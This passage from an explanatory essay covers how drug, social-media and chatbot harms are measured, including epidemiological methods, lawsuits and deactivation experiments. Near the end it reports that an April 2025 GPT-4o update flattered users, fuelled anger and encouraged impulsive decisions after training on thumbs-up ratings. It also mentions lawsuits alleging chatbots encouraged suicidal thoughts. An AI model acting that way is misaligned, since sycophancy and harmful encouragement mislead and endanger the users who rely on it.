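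Eight patients were enough to reveal the harm only because the disease was so rare. If DES had caused the same number of extra cases of a common illness, the doctors in Boston would have had no reason to look for a cause.

### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, increased the risk of heart attacks, which are common even among people who don't take it. US regulators approved it in May 1999. Merck wanted to show that it was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, so it ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen for a median of nine months. Rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of the people who took it had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those who took naproxen.

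Merck's explanation was that naproxen protects the heart, as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results fitted both this theory and the theory that rofecoxib was dangerous. Rofecoxib stayed on the market for almost four years after the results came out.

The APPROVe trial established that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, although Merck had designed it to test whether the drug prevented new growths in the colon. Merck gave either rofecoxib or a placebo to 2,586 people with a history of such growths. Of those on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92, or about one extra event for every 140 people treated for a year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and colleagues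 later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The investigators first reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, which would make it a delayed harm. They later corrected an error in this analysis, and the evidence for a delay turned out to be weak. The trial recorded so few events in the early months that it could easily have missed a risk that was there from the start.

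Many people who take painkillers are at an age when heart attacks are common, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug when a patient had one. Depression and loneliness are common too, so any extra cases a chatbot causes will probably look like all the others, and researchers will need a comparison group to detect them.

### What companies know when a drug goes on sale

Regulators don't expect companies to detect every harm of this kind before approval. The ICH E1 guideline covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening. It recommends that companies treat 1,000 to 1,500 patients in total, including at least 300 for six months, and follow at least 100 for a year.

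If none of these patients suffers a particular harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its rate of 0.2% to 0.3% for all patients, 1% for those treated for six months and 3% for the 100 treated for a year. The guideline therefore gives the least protection against harms that take longest to appear. At the rates in APPROVe, 100 people taking rofecoxib for a year would have had 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 0.8 for 100 people taking a placebo.

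Duijnhoven and colleagues found that about 80% of the 84 long-term medicines they examined met the recommendations. The guideline doesn't explain why its drafters chose 300 and 100. The six medicines that companies later withdrew or regulators suspended had gone through slightly larger trials than those that stayed on the market, with a median of 2,161 patients rather than 1,694. With only six medicines, this difference may well be chance.

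Safety problems often emerge after approval. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2020 based on surrogate outcomes. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%). In most cases it added a warning to the label, but two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years.

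These drugs are not typical, since patients with few alternatives accept more uncertainty. Downing and colleagues (2017) looked at new drugs of all kinds approved between 2001 and 2010. They counted only withdrawals, special safety announcements and the most serious type of warning, and found at least one of these for 32% of the drugs, a median of 4.2 years after approval.

The number of problems found also depends on how hard people look. Mooghali and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 cancer drugs for which the FDA required follow-up studies to include safety analyses had later safety actions, compared with 24 of the other 39. The extra analyses may have uncovered more harms, though the FDA may have asked for them when it was already worried.

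### Bradford Hill's viewpoints

In a 1965 lecture, Austin Bradford Hill, the co-author of the smoking studies, suggested nine things to consider when judging whether an association is causal. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) compares them with more recent methods.

| Viewpoint | What to consider | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the harm among exposed people? | About 25 times as many deaths among the heaviest smokers |
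| Consistency | Do studies of different kinds agree? | Case-control and cohort studies both found a link |
| Specificity | Is the exposure linked to one harm in particular? | Only partly, since smoking causes many diseases |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Patients started smoking long before they fell ill |
| Dose-response | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Death rates rose with the number of cigarettes |
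| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Arsenic was the only carcinogen known in tobacco smoke in 1950 |
| Coherence | Does a causal link fit what else people know about the disease? | Lung cancer was more common in men, who smoked more |
| Experiment | Does the harm decline when people remove the exposure? | Lung cancer became relatively rarer as doctors gave up smoking |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures cause similar harms? | Nickel refining had also caused lung cancer |

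People often call these the Bradford Hill criteria, but Hill wrote that they were not "hard and fast rules of evidence". He cared about whether there was "any other way of explaining the set of facts before us".

The evidence against smoking would have done badly on a strict checklist in 1950, when the mechanism was obscure. A checklist can also let through a false association. In the imaginary town, the link between chatbot use and loneliness came entirely from the newcomers. Other towns with lonely newcomers would show the same pattern, and most people would find it plausible that chatbots make people lonely, so the association could pass several of Hill's tests.

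Epidemiologists have since developed more precise ways to look for other explanations. One is the causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Shimonovich and colleagues use alcohol and tuberculosis as an example. Overcrowding can lead to both, so researchers should compare drinkers with non-drinkers who live in similarly crowded conditions. A diagram can also show what researchers should not adjust for. If a chatbot makes adolescents depressed by keeping them awake, comparing only those who sleep equally well would hide the harm.

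Shimonovich and colleagues also argue that a dose-response relationship is weaker evidence than people think, because confounding can easily produce one. For example, the loneliest people may use a chatbot the most. Since few exposures cause only one disease, they suggest replacing specificity with negative controls, which are outcomes that the exposure cannot plausibly affect but the suspected confounders would.

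The study of British doctors offers a rough check on whether smokers were simply less healthy people. Doll and colleagues grouped 13 cancers for which earlier evidence of a link with smoking was sparse or inconsistent. Men who had never smoked died of these cancers at a rate of 65.9 per 100,000 a year, and current cigarette smokers at a rate of 62.6. If smokers had simply been less healthy, they would probably have died more often of these cancers too.

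The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, extends Cornfield's argument. Suppose a hidden cause is $B$ times as common among exposed people and multiplies the risk of the harm by $D$. Even if the exposure is harmless, the hidden cause can produce a relative risk of up to $BD/(B+D-1)$. The E-value is the answer when the two numbers are equal. Setting $E^2/(2E-1) = RR$ and solving for $E$ gives

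$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}.$$

*Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (Leija-Martinez, Ensaldo-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) applies the E-value to a study in which women who became obese had 2.7 times the odds of developing asthma. The E-value is 4.8, so a hidden cause would have to be 4.8 times as common among these women as among the other women, and multiply the risk of asthma by 4.8, to explain the whole association. For the smokers in the Surgeon General's seven cohorts, the E-value is about 21.

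A relative risk of 1.2 has an E-value of 1.7. Many ordinary differences between people could be that strongly associated with both the exposure and the outcome, so a small harm found in an observational study is much easier to explain away than a large one, even when it is real. The E-value also does not account for badly measured exposures or a biased choice of participants, because it covers only confounding.

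### Chatbots and depression in adolescents

Parikh and colleagues propose studying AI as epidemiologists study air pollution. They distinguish personal exposure, which is a person's own use of AI, from ambient exposure, which reaches people whether or not they use it. They want researchers to record which systems people use, how intensively, for what purpose and how much they depend on them. If researchers asked only how often teenagers use a chatbot, they could not distinguish a daily user who wants help with algebra from one who wants company at night.

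The main example is a proposed study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression. It would enrol adolescents aged 13 to 17 who have never been diagnosed with depression and track their chatbot use for 12 months with questionnaires and app logs. The outcome would be a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire for adolescents. The researchers would adjust for earlier mental health, family income and education, social media use and friendships.

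This outline is sensible, but its results depend heavily on who enters the study and when. Miguel Hernán and James Robins recommend target trial emulation for such problems. Researchers write down the randomized trial they would run if they could, then imitate it as closely as possible with observational data. Here, the trial would take adolescents who had not yet started using a chatbot, assign half of them to use one daily, and follow everyone from the day of assignment.

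Imitating the trial means starting follow-up at first use, which captures early harms that a study could otherwise easily miss. Suppose 10,000 adolescents start using a chatbot, which makes 200 of them depressed within six months and has no effect after that. A study that began in the seventh month and excluded anyone already depressed would find no harm. The chatbot might even appear protective, because the study would have excluded the most vulnerable users but not the equally vulnerable non-users.

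Reverse causation is harder to deal with than it was for smoking. An adolescent might feel low in February, turn to a chatbot in March and receive a diagnosis of depression in April. In the records, chatbot use comes before depression, although the low mood came first. Excluding people with a previous diagnosis doesn't solve this. Researchers would need to measure mood before anyone starts using a chatbot, and could check whether the association remains when they exclude diagnoses made in the first few months of use. They could also test whether depression this year is associated with starting to use a chatbot next year. The later use can't have caused the earlier depression, so a strong association would point to reverse causation or a shared cause.

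Mood and use may also keep influencing each other. If a chatbot lowers someone's mood in March, and the low mood leads to more use in April, then adjusting for mood in March removes part of the harm from the estimate. Without that adjustment, mood confounds the estimated effect of use in April. Parikh and colleagues recommend methods that Robins and others developed for this situation. One of them, the marginal structural model, weights each person at each time so that, in the weighted data, current use no longer depends on measured past mood. It works only if the researchers have measured all the important reasons why people use the chatbot more or less.

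Cigarettes change little over a year, but a chatbot may change several times. A model update can make it warmer or stricter overnight, and it also adapts to each user. A study of a year's use therefore estimates the average effect of the versions people received, and the result may not apply to the next model.

Updates can also help researchers, because an update changes many people's exposure on the same day, regardless of how those people feel. Parikh and colleagues suggest using updates as natural experiments. Researchers could compare the trend in new cases of depression before and after an update with the trend among people whose chatbot didn't change. Without that second group, it would be hard to distinguish the effect of an update released at the start of the school year from the effect of going back to school.

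Non-users may also make a poor comparison group. About two-thirds of American teenagers have used a chatbot, according to a survey that Parikh and colleagues cite, and the rest may be unusual in other ways. Doll and Hill had only 27 non-smokers among their 649 male controls, but they could also compare heavy smokers with light ones. A chatbot study could likewise compare heavy and light users, though Parikh and colleagues warn that moderate use might help people while extreme use harms them. If so, harm would not rise steadily with use, and failing to find a steady rise would not show that the chatbot is harmless.

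With good data, a study like this could provide fairly convincing evidence that heavy use doubles the risk of depression. A 20% increase would be much harder to establish.

### Whether the product harmed a particular person

If researchers did establish that using a chatbot raises adolescents' risk of becoming depressed within a year by 20%, from 8% to 9.6%, they would have shown general causation, which means that a product can cause a harm. They still wouldn't know whether the chatbot caused a particular user's depression, which is the question of specific causation.

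Among 1,000 users, 96 would become depressed, and 80 would have done so anyway. If nothing else distinguishes the 96, the usual estimate of the probability that the chatbot caused any one person's depression is

$$\frac{RR - 1}{RR} = \frac{1.2 - 1}{1.2} \approx 17\%.$$

Civil courts generally require the person suing to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which on this formula means a relative risk above 2. In 1995 a US appeals court applied this test to claims that the drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. A claim for a man who smoked 25 cigarettes a day and died of lung cancer would pass, because the probability that smoking caused his cancer is 96%. A claim for someone who had a heart attack on rofecoxib would fail, because the probability is 48%, even though a randomized trial had shown that the drug was harmful. The claims of all 96 depressed adolescents would also fail.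 With ten million users, the chatbot would cause 160,000 extra cases of depression a year, and all the resulting claims could fail.

Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that this use of the formula is a mistake. It counts only the extra cases, but a product can also contribute to a case that would have happened anyway, for example by bringing it forward. Suppose the chatbot caused 40 of the 80 adolescents to become depressed in May instead of November. The number of cases in the year is still 96, so the relative risk is still 1.2, but the chatbot contributed to 56 of the 96 cases, or 58%.

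The formula also underestimates the share if a chatbot helps some people and harms others. If it prevented 20 of the original 80 cases, it must have caused 36 new ones to bring the total to 96, which is 38% of cases rather than 17%. The formula therefore gives a minimum for the share of cases to which the product contributed, assuming the relative risk is accurate. Estimating the true share from data on how many people fall ill requires further assumptions about how the product causes harm.

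Many epidemiologists think this criticism is right, and it undermines any rule that a claim must fail when the relative risk is below 2. But it doesn't help a court decide which of the 96 adolescents the chatbot harmed. A developer deciding whether to release a model has an easier task, because it needs to know only how many people the model is likely to harm, not which ones.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

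Families have already taken these questions to court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. Parikh and colleagues give Garcia's allegations too much weight when they cite the lawsuit among their evidence that companion chatbots foster emotional dependency in adolescents.

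In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They blame the product's design, as plaintiffs in the social media lawsuits do. Much of their case rests on his conversations with ChatGPT, which they say encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI replied that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

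OpenAI's argument about his history concerns what would have happened without the chatbot. That question is less decisive under California law than the formula suggests, because a plaintiff generally has to show that the product was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not its only cause. A product that worsened an existing problem can qualify. This standard is closer to Greenland and Robins's idea of contributing to a case than to a count of extra cases.

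The conversations are also a kind of evidence that smokers never had. A transcript can show whether a chatbot encouraged someone or urged them to get help, and how the person responded, so a court need not treat that person as an average user with a 17% probability. But it can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, so a court has to judge that from the person's history and from studies of other users, of which there are few. In April 2026 Parikh and colleagues wrote that no nationally representative survey linked AI use to health outcomes.

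## How social scientists measured the effects of social media

Among digital products suspected of harming people on a large scale, social media is the closest precedent for chatbots. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.24 billion active users in late 2025. Critics blame social media for depression, anxiety and loneliness, which are common and have many other causes. The average effects in the largest studies are below 0.1 standard deviations (SD), and after more than a decade researchers still disagree about whether they amount to a serious problem.

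### The dispute over correlations

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a recent episode of major depression rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to figures cited in *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022). Social media spread during the same years. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt think it caused much of the increase, especially among girls, and Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) encouraged schools and governments to restrict phones and social media. Three other psychologists, Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski and Candice Odgers, think the evidence is too weak for that conclusion.

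Many things changed in those years, so both sides turned to surveys that ask individual teenagers about their habits and mood. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of about 355,000 British and American adolescents in thousands of different ways, because the answer can depend on which questions a researcher picks. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about −0.06. Eating potatoes had a similar association with well-being. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues objected that this figure combined girls with boys and social media with television. In 2022 they reanalysed the data for girls and social media alone and found correlations with poor mental health of roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

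Such numbers can sound trivial or alarming depending on how people present them. A correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of the variation. But suppose mental health scores follow a normal distribution and the worst-off 10% of girls count as depressed. With that correlation, 13.5% of girls who use social media one standard deviation more than average would be depressed, compared with 6.5% of those who use it one standard deviation less than average. With a correlation of 0.06, the figures would be about 11% and 9%.

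Neither correlation shows that social media caused any of the depression. As Braghieri and colleagues point out, depressed people may use social media more, and a breakup can leave someone unhappy and with more time to spend online. Odgers argued in 2024 that when studies find a link over time, it is usually because young people who already have mental health problems use social media more or differently. Haidt argues that comparing individuals can also understate the harm. Once most of a class is on Instagram, a girl who stays off it may suffer too, because her friends arrange their social lives there.

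Most of these surveys also rely on people's estimates of how much they use their phones. Parry and colleagues (2021) combined studies that had both estimates and automatic logs, and found a correlation of only 0.38 between the two. If the errors were random, a true correlation of 0.2 between use and depression would appear as about 0.08. But if unhappy people overestimate their use more than others do, the errors could produce a correlation even if use and depression are unrelated.

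The average may also apply to few individual teenagers. Li and colleagues cite a study in which the association between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and small or absent for the rest.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's staggered launch let researchers study its effects without comparing people who chose social media with people who didn't. The site opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and added other colleges in stages until it admitted the general public in September 2006. Users needed an email address from an admitted college, so when students could join depended on when Facebook reached their college. Braghieri and colleagues compiled the launch dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page. The organisers of a national student health survey then linked these dates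 to more than 430,000 responses.

A direct comparison of colleges with and without Facebook would have been misleading, because the early ones were more selective and their students already had worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues compared changes instead, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that depression rises from 27% to 31% at colleges that get Facebook and from 25% to 27% at colleges that are still waiting. The estimated effect of Facebook is

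$$(31 - 27) - (27 - 25) = 2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount in both groups of colleges. Permanent differences between the colleges don't bias the estimate, and neither does a recession that affects all students equally. But it would be wrong if, for example, academic pressure had started to rise at selective colleges just as Facebook reached them.

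Braghieri and colleagues tested the assumption by checking whether the groups were already moving apart before Facebook arrived, and found no sign of this in the preceding eight semesters. They also compared students at the same college in the same semester whose exposure to Facebook differed in length because they enrolled in different years. This comparison doesn't require different colleges to follow parallel trends, and it also pointed to harm, which grew with the length of exposure.

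In the main analysis, Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from 25%. The effect on mental health is about 22% as large as that of losing a job.

The interval is wide for an analysis of 360,000 students because Facebook reached whole colleges at once and students at the same college resemble each other. A trial that randomly assigned individuals to two groups of about 1,800 would have been just as precise.

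About 85% of students joined Facebook, but the survey didn't record which ones. The estimate therefore covers everyone at a college, including students who stayed off Facebook while their friends used it. The harm was larger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus or had less money. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. Both results fit the theory that Facebook harmed students by making them feel that others had better social lives.

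Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. This figure deserves much less confidence because they assume that an effect measured around 2005 stayed the same for well over a decade, and that harm does not accumulate, although their own results suggest that it does. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong.

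Facebook in 2005 was also a different product, with profiles and friend lists but no feed of content or general photo sharing, according to *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on the study. The natural experiment was short because the vast majority of American colleges had access by the end of 2005, leaving almost none without it for comparison. The most robust versions of the analysis can follow the effect for only two semesters after Facebook's arrival.

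### Paying people to leave

Researchers can hardly assign people to use social media for years, but they can pay some users to leave it for a few weeks. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues offered a random group of American Facebook users $102 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivating improved well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. By Lehr's formula, detecting an effect of that size takes about 2,000 people per group. The experiment had 1,637 people in total, but measuring their well-being beforehand made it more precise.

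Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, who had also worked on the 2018 experiment, then ran a much larger one with other researchers before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the others $25 to stay off it for the first week only. The groups therefore differed in the last five weeks and in how much they were paid. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the past four weeks.

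Leaving Facebook improved an index of these emotions by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the study's many outcomes, most of which were political. (*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found little or no effect on people's political views.) The average improvement across both platforms was equivalent to about 4% of people going from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average.

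Allcott and colleagues found only seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The average effect was 0.11 SD, but the results varied widely. The improvement was 0.47 SD in one experiment with 140 people and 0.02 SD in another with 151.

The larger experiment also offers some support for Haidt's concern about young women. Leaving Instagram improved the emotions of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as for any other group. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the evidence that the groups really differed was borderline (p = 0.062). Among people who left Facebook, those over 35 benefited more.

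Some participants let the researchers log their phone use, which showed how they used the time they gained. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on their phones. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with alternatives such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. If those do similar harm, leaving one platform will make little difference even if social media as a whole is quite harmful.

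Stopping for a few weeks may also fail to undo the effects of years of use. Someone who has spent ten years on Instagram might have fewer close friends as a result, and would be unlikely to make new ones in five weeks. If years of use had made people 0.3 SD worse off, and a tenth of the remaining harm faded each month after they left, a five-week experiment would find an improvement of only about 0.03 SD. A short experiment could also overestimate the harm, if people feel better when they first leave but the benefit wears off.

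The participants were unusual too. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. It excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave the platform, which probably ruled out many of the most attached users. It also excluded everyone under 18, although the public dispute is mainly about teenagers.

Despite these limits, the experiment also tests the methods used in correlational studies. Allcott and colleagues analysed their data as if they had not run an experiment, first by comparing people who used the platforms to different degrees and then by following changes within the same people. Both methods gave biased estimates, in unpredictable directions and sometimes with the wrong sign. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute over correlations, because the size of a correlation is not a reliable guide to whether the platforms are safe or harmful.

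### Platforms that users would prefer to be without

When one student leaves Instagram, their friends are still on it. If being left out is unpleasant, an experiment that removes individuals can make a platform look good for its users even when they would all be better off without it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, investigated this possibility with more than 1,000 American college students.

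Researchers asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and varied what would happen to the other participants at their university. To encourage honest answers, they told students they might later receive a real offer at a randomly chosen price, but only if their answers implied they would accept it. The table gives the average value that current users placed on keeping the platform. A negative number means they would pay to get rid of it.

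| Who would leave | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | $55 | $47 |
| The student, after the researchers had asked the others to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| The student and all the others together | −$24 | −$6 |

These figures also imply how much students dislike being left out. Let $u(1,X)$ be the value of using TikTok when a share $X$ of other people use it, and $u(0,X)$ the value of staying off it while they do. Set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero. The usual measure of what a product is worth to a user compares the first two:

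$$u(1,X) - u(0,X) = 55.$$

However, the average user is worse off than on a campus where TikTok doesn't exist, since $u(1,X) = -24$. Being the only student without TikTok would be even worse, since $u(0,X) = -24 - 55 = -79$, a loss of $79 over four weeks. Using TikTok recovers $55 of that loss, so the student keeps using it but remains $24 worse off than if nobody had it.

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Users who wished a platform didn't exist most often said they stayed on it for fear of missing out. People who didn't use the platforms wanted them gone even more, and 83% of those who didn't use TikTok would have paid something to remove it from campus. To check that students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps. Students still valued these apps when the alternative was everyone losing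 them, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The dollar amounts are less certain than the general pattern. The researchers said they would carry out the collective deactivation only if they could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 60% of TikTok users in the experiment were willing to pay to remove it from their campus, but Bursztyn and colleagues report that only 33% of users said they would prefer a world without it.

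The evidence of harm to the health of whole groups is less clear than the evidence from people's preferences, which don't measure health. Facebook's arrival at entire colleges changed severe depression by about as much (0.07 SD) as individual deactivation changed feeling depressed in the 2018 experiment (0.09 SD). If being surrounded by Facebook users did much additional harm, the college study might have found a noticeably larger effect. Braghieri and colleagues make this comparison themselves but warn that the two studies involved different people, years and methods.

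### Bans for minors

In principle, a ban that covers a whole age group should reveal collective effects that studies of individual deactivation miss. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. However, a 14-year-old can still legally watch YouTube without an account, as *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026) explains.

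Early evidence suggests that Australia's social media ban has not changed children's habits much. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes a study in the *British Medical Journal* that surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after it began. More than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, often through their own accounts and sometimes through fake or borrowed ones. Daily use stayed about the same among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds.

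Australia's ban has changed children's exposure to social media too little to be a good test of whether social media harms them. If giving it up improves a child's emotional state by 0.06 SD, as leaving Facebook did for adults, and the ban has stopped at most 15% of children from using it, the average improvement in the age group is at most 0.009 SD. Detecting that would take nearly 200,000 children per group. The government's evaluation, run by Stanford's Social Media Lab, follows just over 4,000.

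For that evaluation, researchers surveyed children aged 10 to 15, and one parent of each, before the law took effect and three months later. According to Geraghty and Goldstein, they will repeat the survey after six months, one year and two years. If enforcement improves, the later surveys could be much more informative. Until then, a finding of no improvement in children's mental health would be a reasonable criticism of the ban but weak evidence that social media is safe.

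The evaluators also lack an obvious comparison group, because the law took effect across Australia on the same day. The children in the study are growing older, and teenagers' mood tends to change with age anyway. Comparing 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds would help, but the two groups share schools and friends.

The United States could eventually offer a better natural experiment. Geraghty and Goldstein count 12 states with some kind of law restricting minors' use of social media, though courts have blocked most of these laws. If courts allow them to take effect at different times, researchers could compare changes between states as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges.

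### The addiction trials

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge upheld the verdict in June. The jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive. NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that the award was $6 million and that both companies appealed in July.

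The verdict does little to settle the scientific dispute, because the jury had to decide whether the platforms harmed one particular person, and average effects can neither prove nor rule that out. The case matters more as an incentive for companies to study the effects of their designs. Families and school districts have filed thousands of similar claims, so a company that doesn't study these effects may have to defend its design in court years later.

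### From social media to AI products

The size of social media's effects is a poor guide to the size of a chatbot's. Facebook seems to have harmed students partly by showing them other people's social lives, which a chatbot doesn't do. Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots could influence people through a tighter feedback loop. A feed mostly selects and orders existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a reply that answers a user's latest objection, infer what the user is afraid of, and remember it in the next session. They present this as a hypothesis about design and don't estimate how much difference it makes. The same abilities could make a chatbot better at helping people, so even the direction of its average effect could differ from social media's.

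The research methods are easier to transfer to AI. A study that pays people to give up a chatbot should record what they use instead, since many would probably switch to a rival. Studying people who haven't started using chatbots would reveal more about long-term harm than asking habitual users to stop for a month. These non-users are easiest to find when a product is new, which is a good reason to begin early.

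The college study was possible because Facebook reached different colleges at different times, and because students had been answering the same health survey questions since 2000. ChatGPT, by contrast, became available in most of the world on a single day in November 2022. A developer could make a similar study possible for a new product by staging its release to whole universities or regions in random order, provided that somebody had started measuring people's mental health beforehand.

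Some AI products could create traps like the one Bursztyn and colleagues describe. A student might use a chatbot to write essays because classmates do and the teacher grades on a curve. A job applicant might use one because every other cover letter is now polished. The pressure would come more from competition than from a fear of missing out, but heavy use would again be poor evidence that users are better off. Researchers could ask students how much they would pay to keep the chatbot, first if only they would lose it and then if their classmates would lose it too. This trap seems less likely with companion chatbots, which people mostly use in private, although friends may still see less of the user.

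Slow research is a bigger problem for AI than it was for social media. Braghieri and colleagues published their study 18 years after Facebook opened at Harvard, and the 2020 experiment's results on emotions appeared more than four years after it ended. An AI company may replace its model several times a year. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by randomly varying features likely to outlast any one model, such as memory or a warm tone, and measuring their effects.

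## Tests of model outputs and simulated conversations

Studies of people take months or years, which is one reason AI developers rely so heavily on tests of the model itself. A developer can send a new model thousands of messages overnight and use a second model to grade the replies. Such tests can measure a small change in behaviour very precisely, but only if the developer has thought to look for it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT with a serious fault that none of the company's tests measured.

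### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

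A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below an honest one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering reply's score. With any one change, the honest reply still scores 0.6 points higher, but with all three, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher and training pushes the model towards flattery. A developer that tested the changes one at a time would probably miss the problem.

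The combined update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and decided to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

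The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and as one of its measures of success. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so a model that had learned to flatter users would get good ratings in both training and the test.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

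Before launch, OpenAI had no test of how often the model flattered people or agreed with them without good reason. It had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The A/B test also showed little about how people's conversations would develop. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

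OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, but users complained within days. They might never have noticed a smaller fault. If an update raised the share of sycophantic replies from 10% to 12%, no individual user could detect the change. A developer could, but only if it was measuring sycophancy. By Lehr's formula, it would need to grade about 3,900 replies from each version, which is inexpensive.

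OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's personality, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. The second promise is probably more important, since a new test covers only the fault that prompted it.

### Tests that developers have added

Long conversations were another gap. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give a reply that breaks its rules many messages later.

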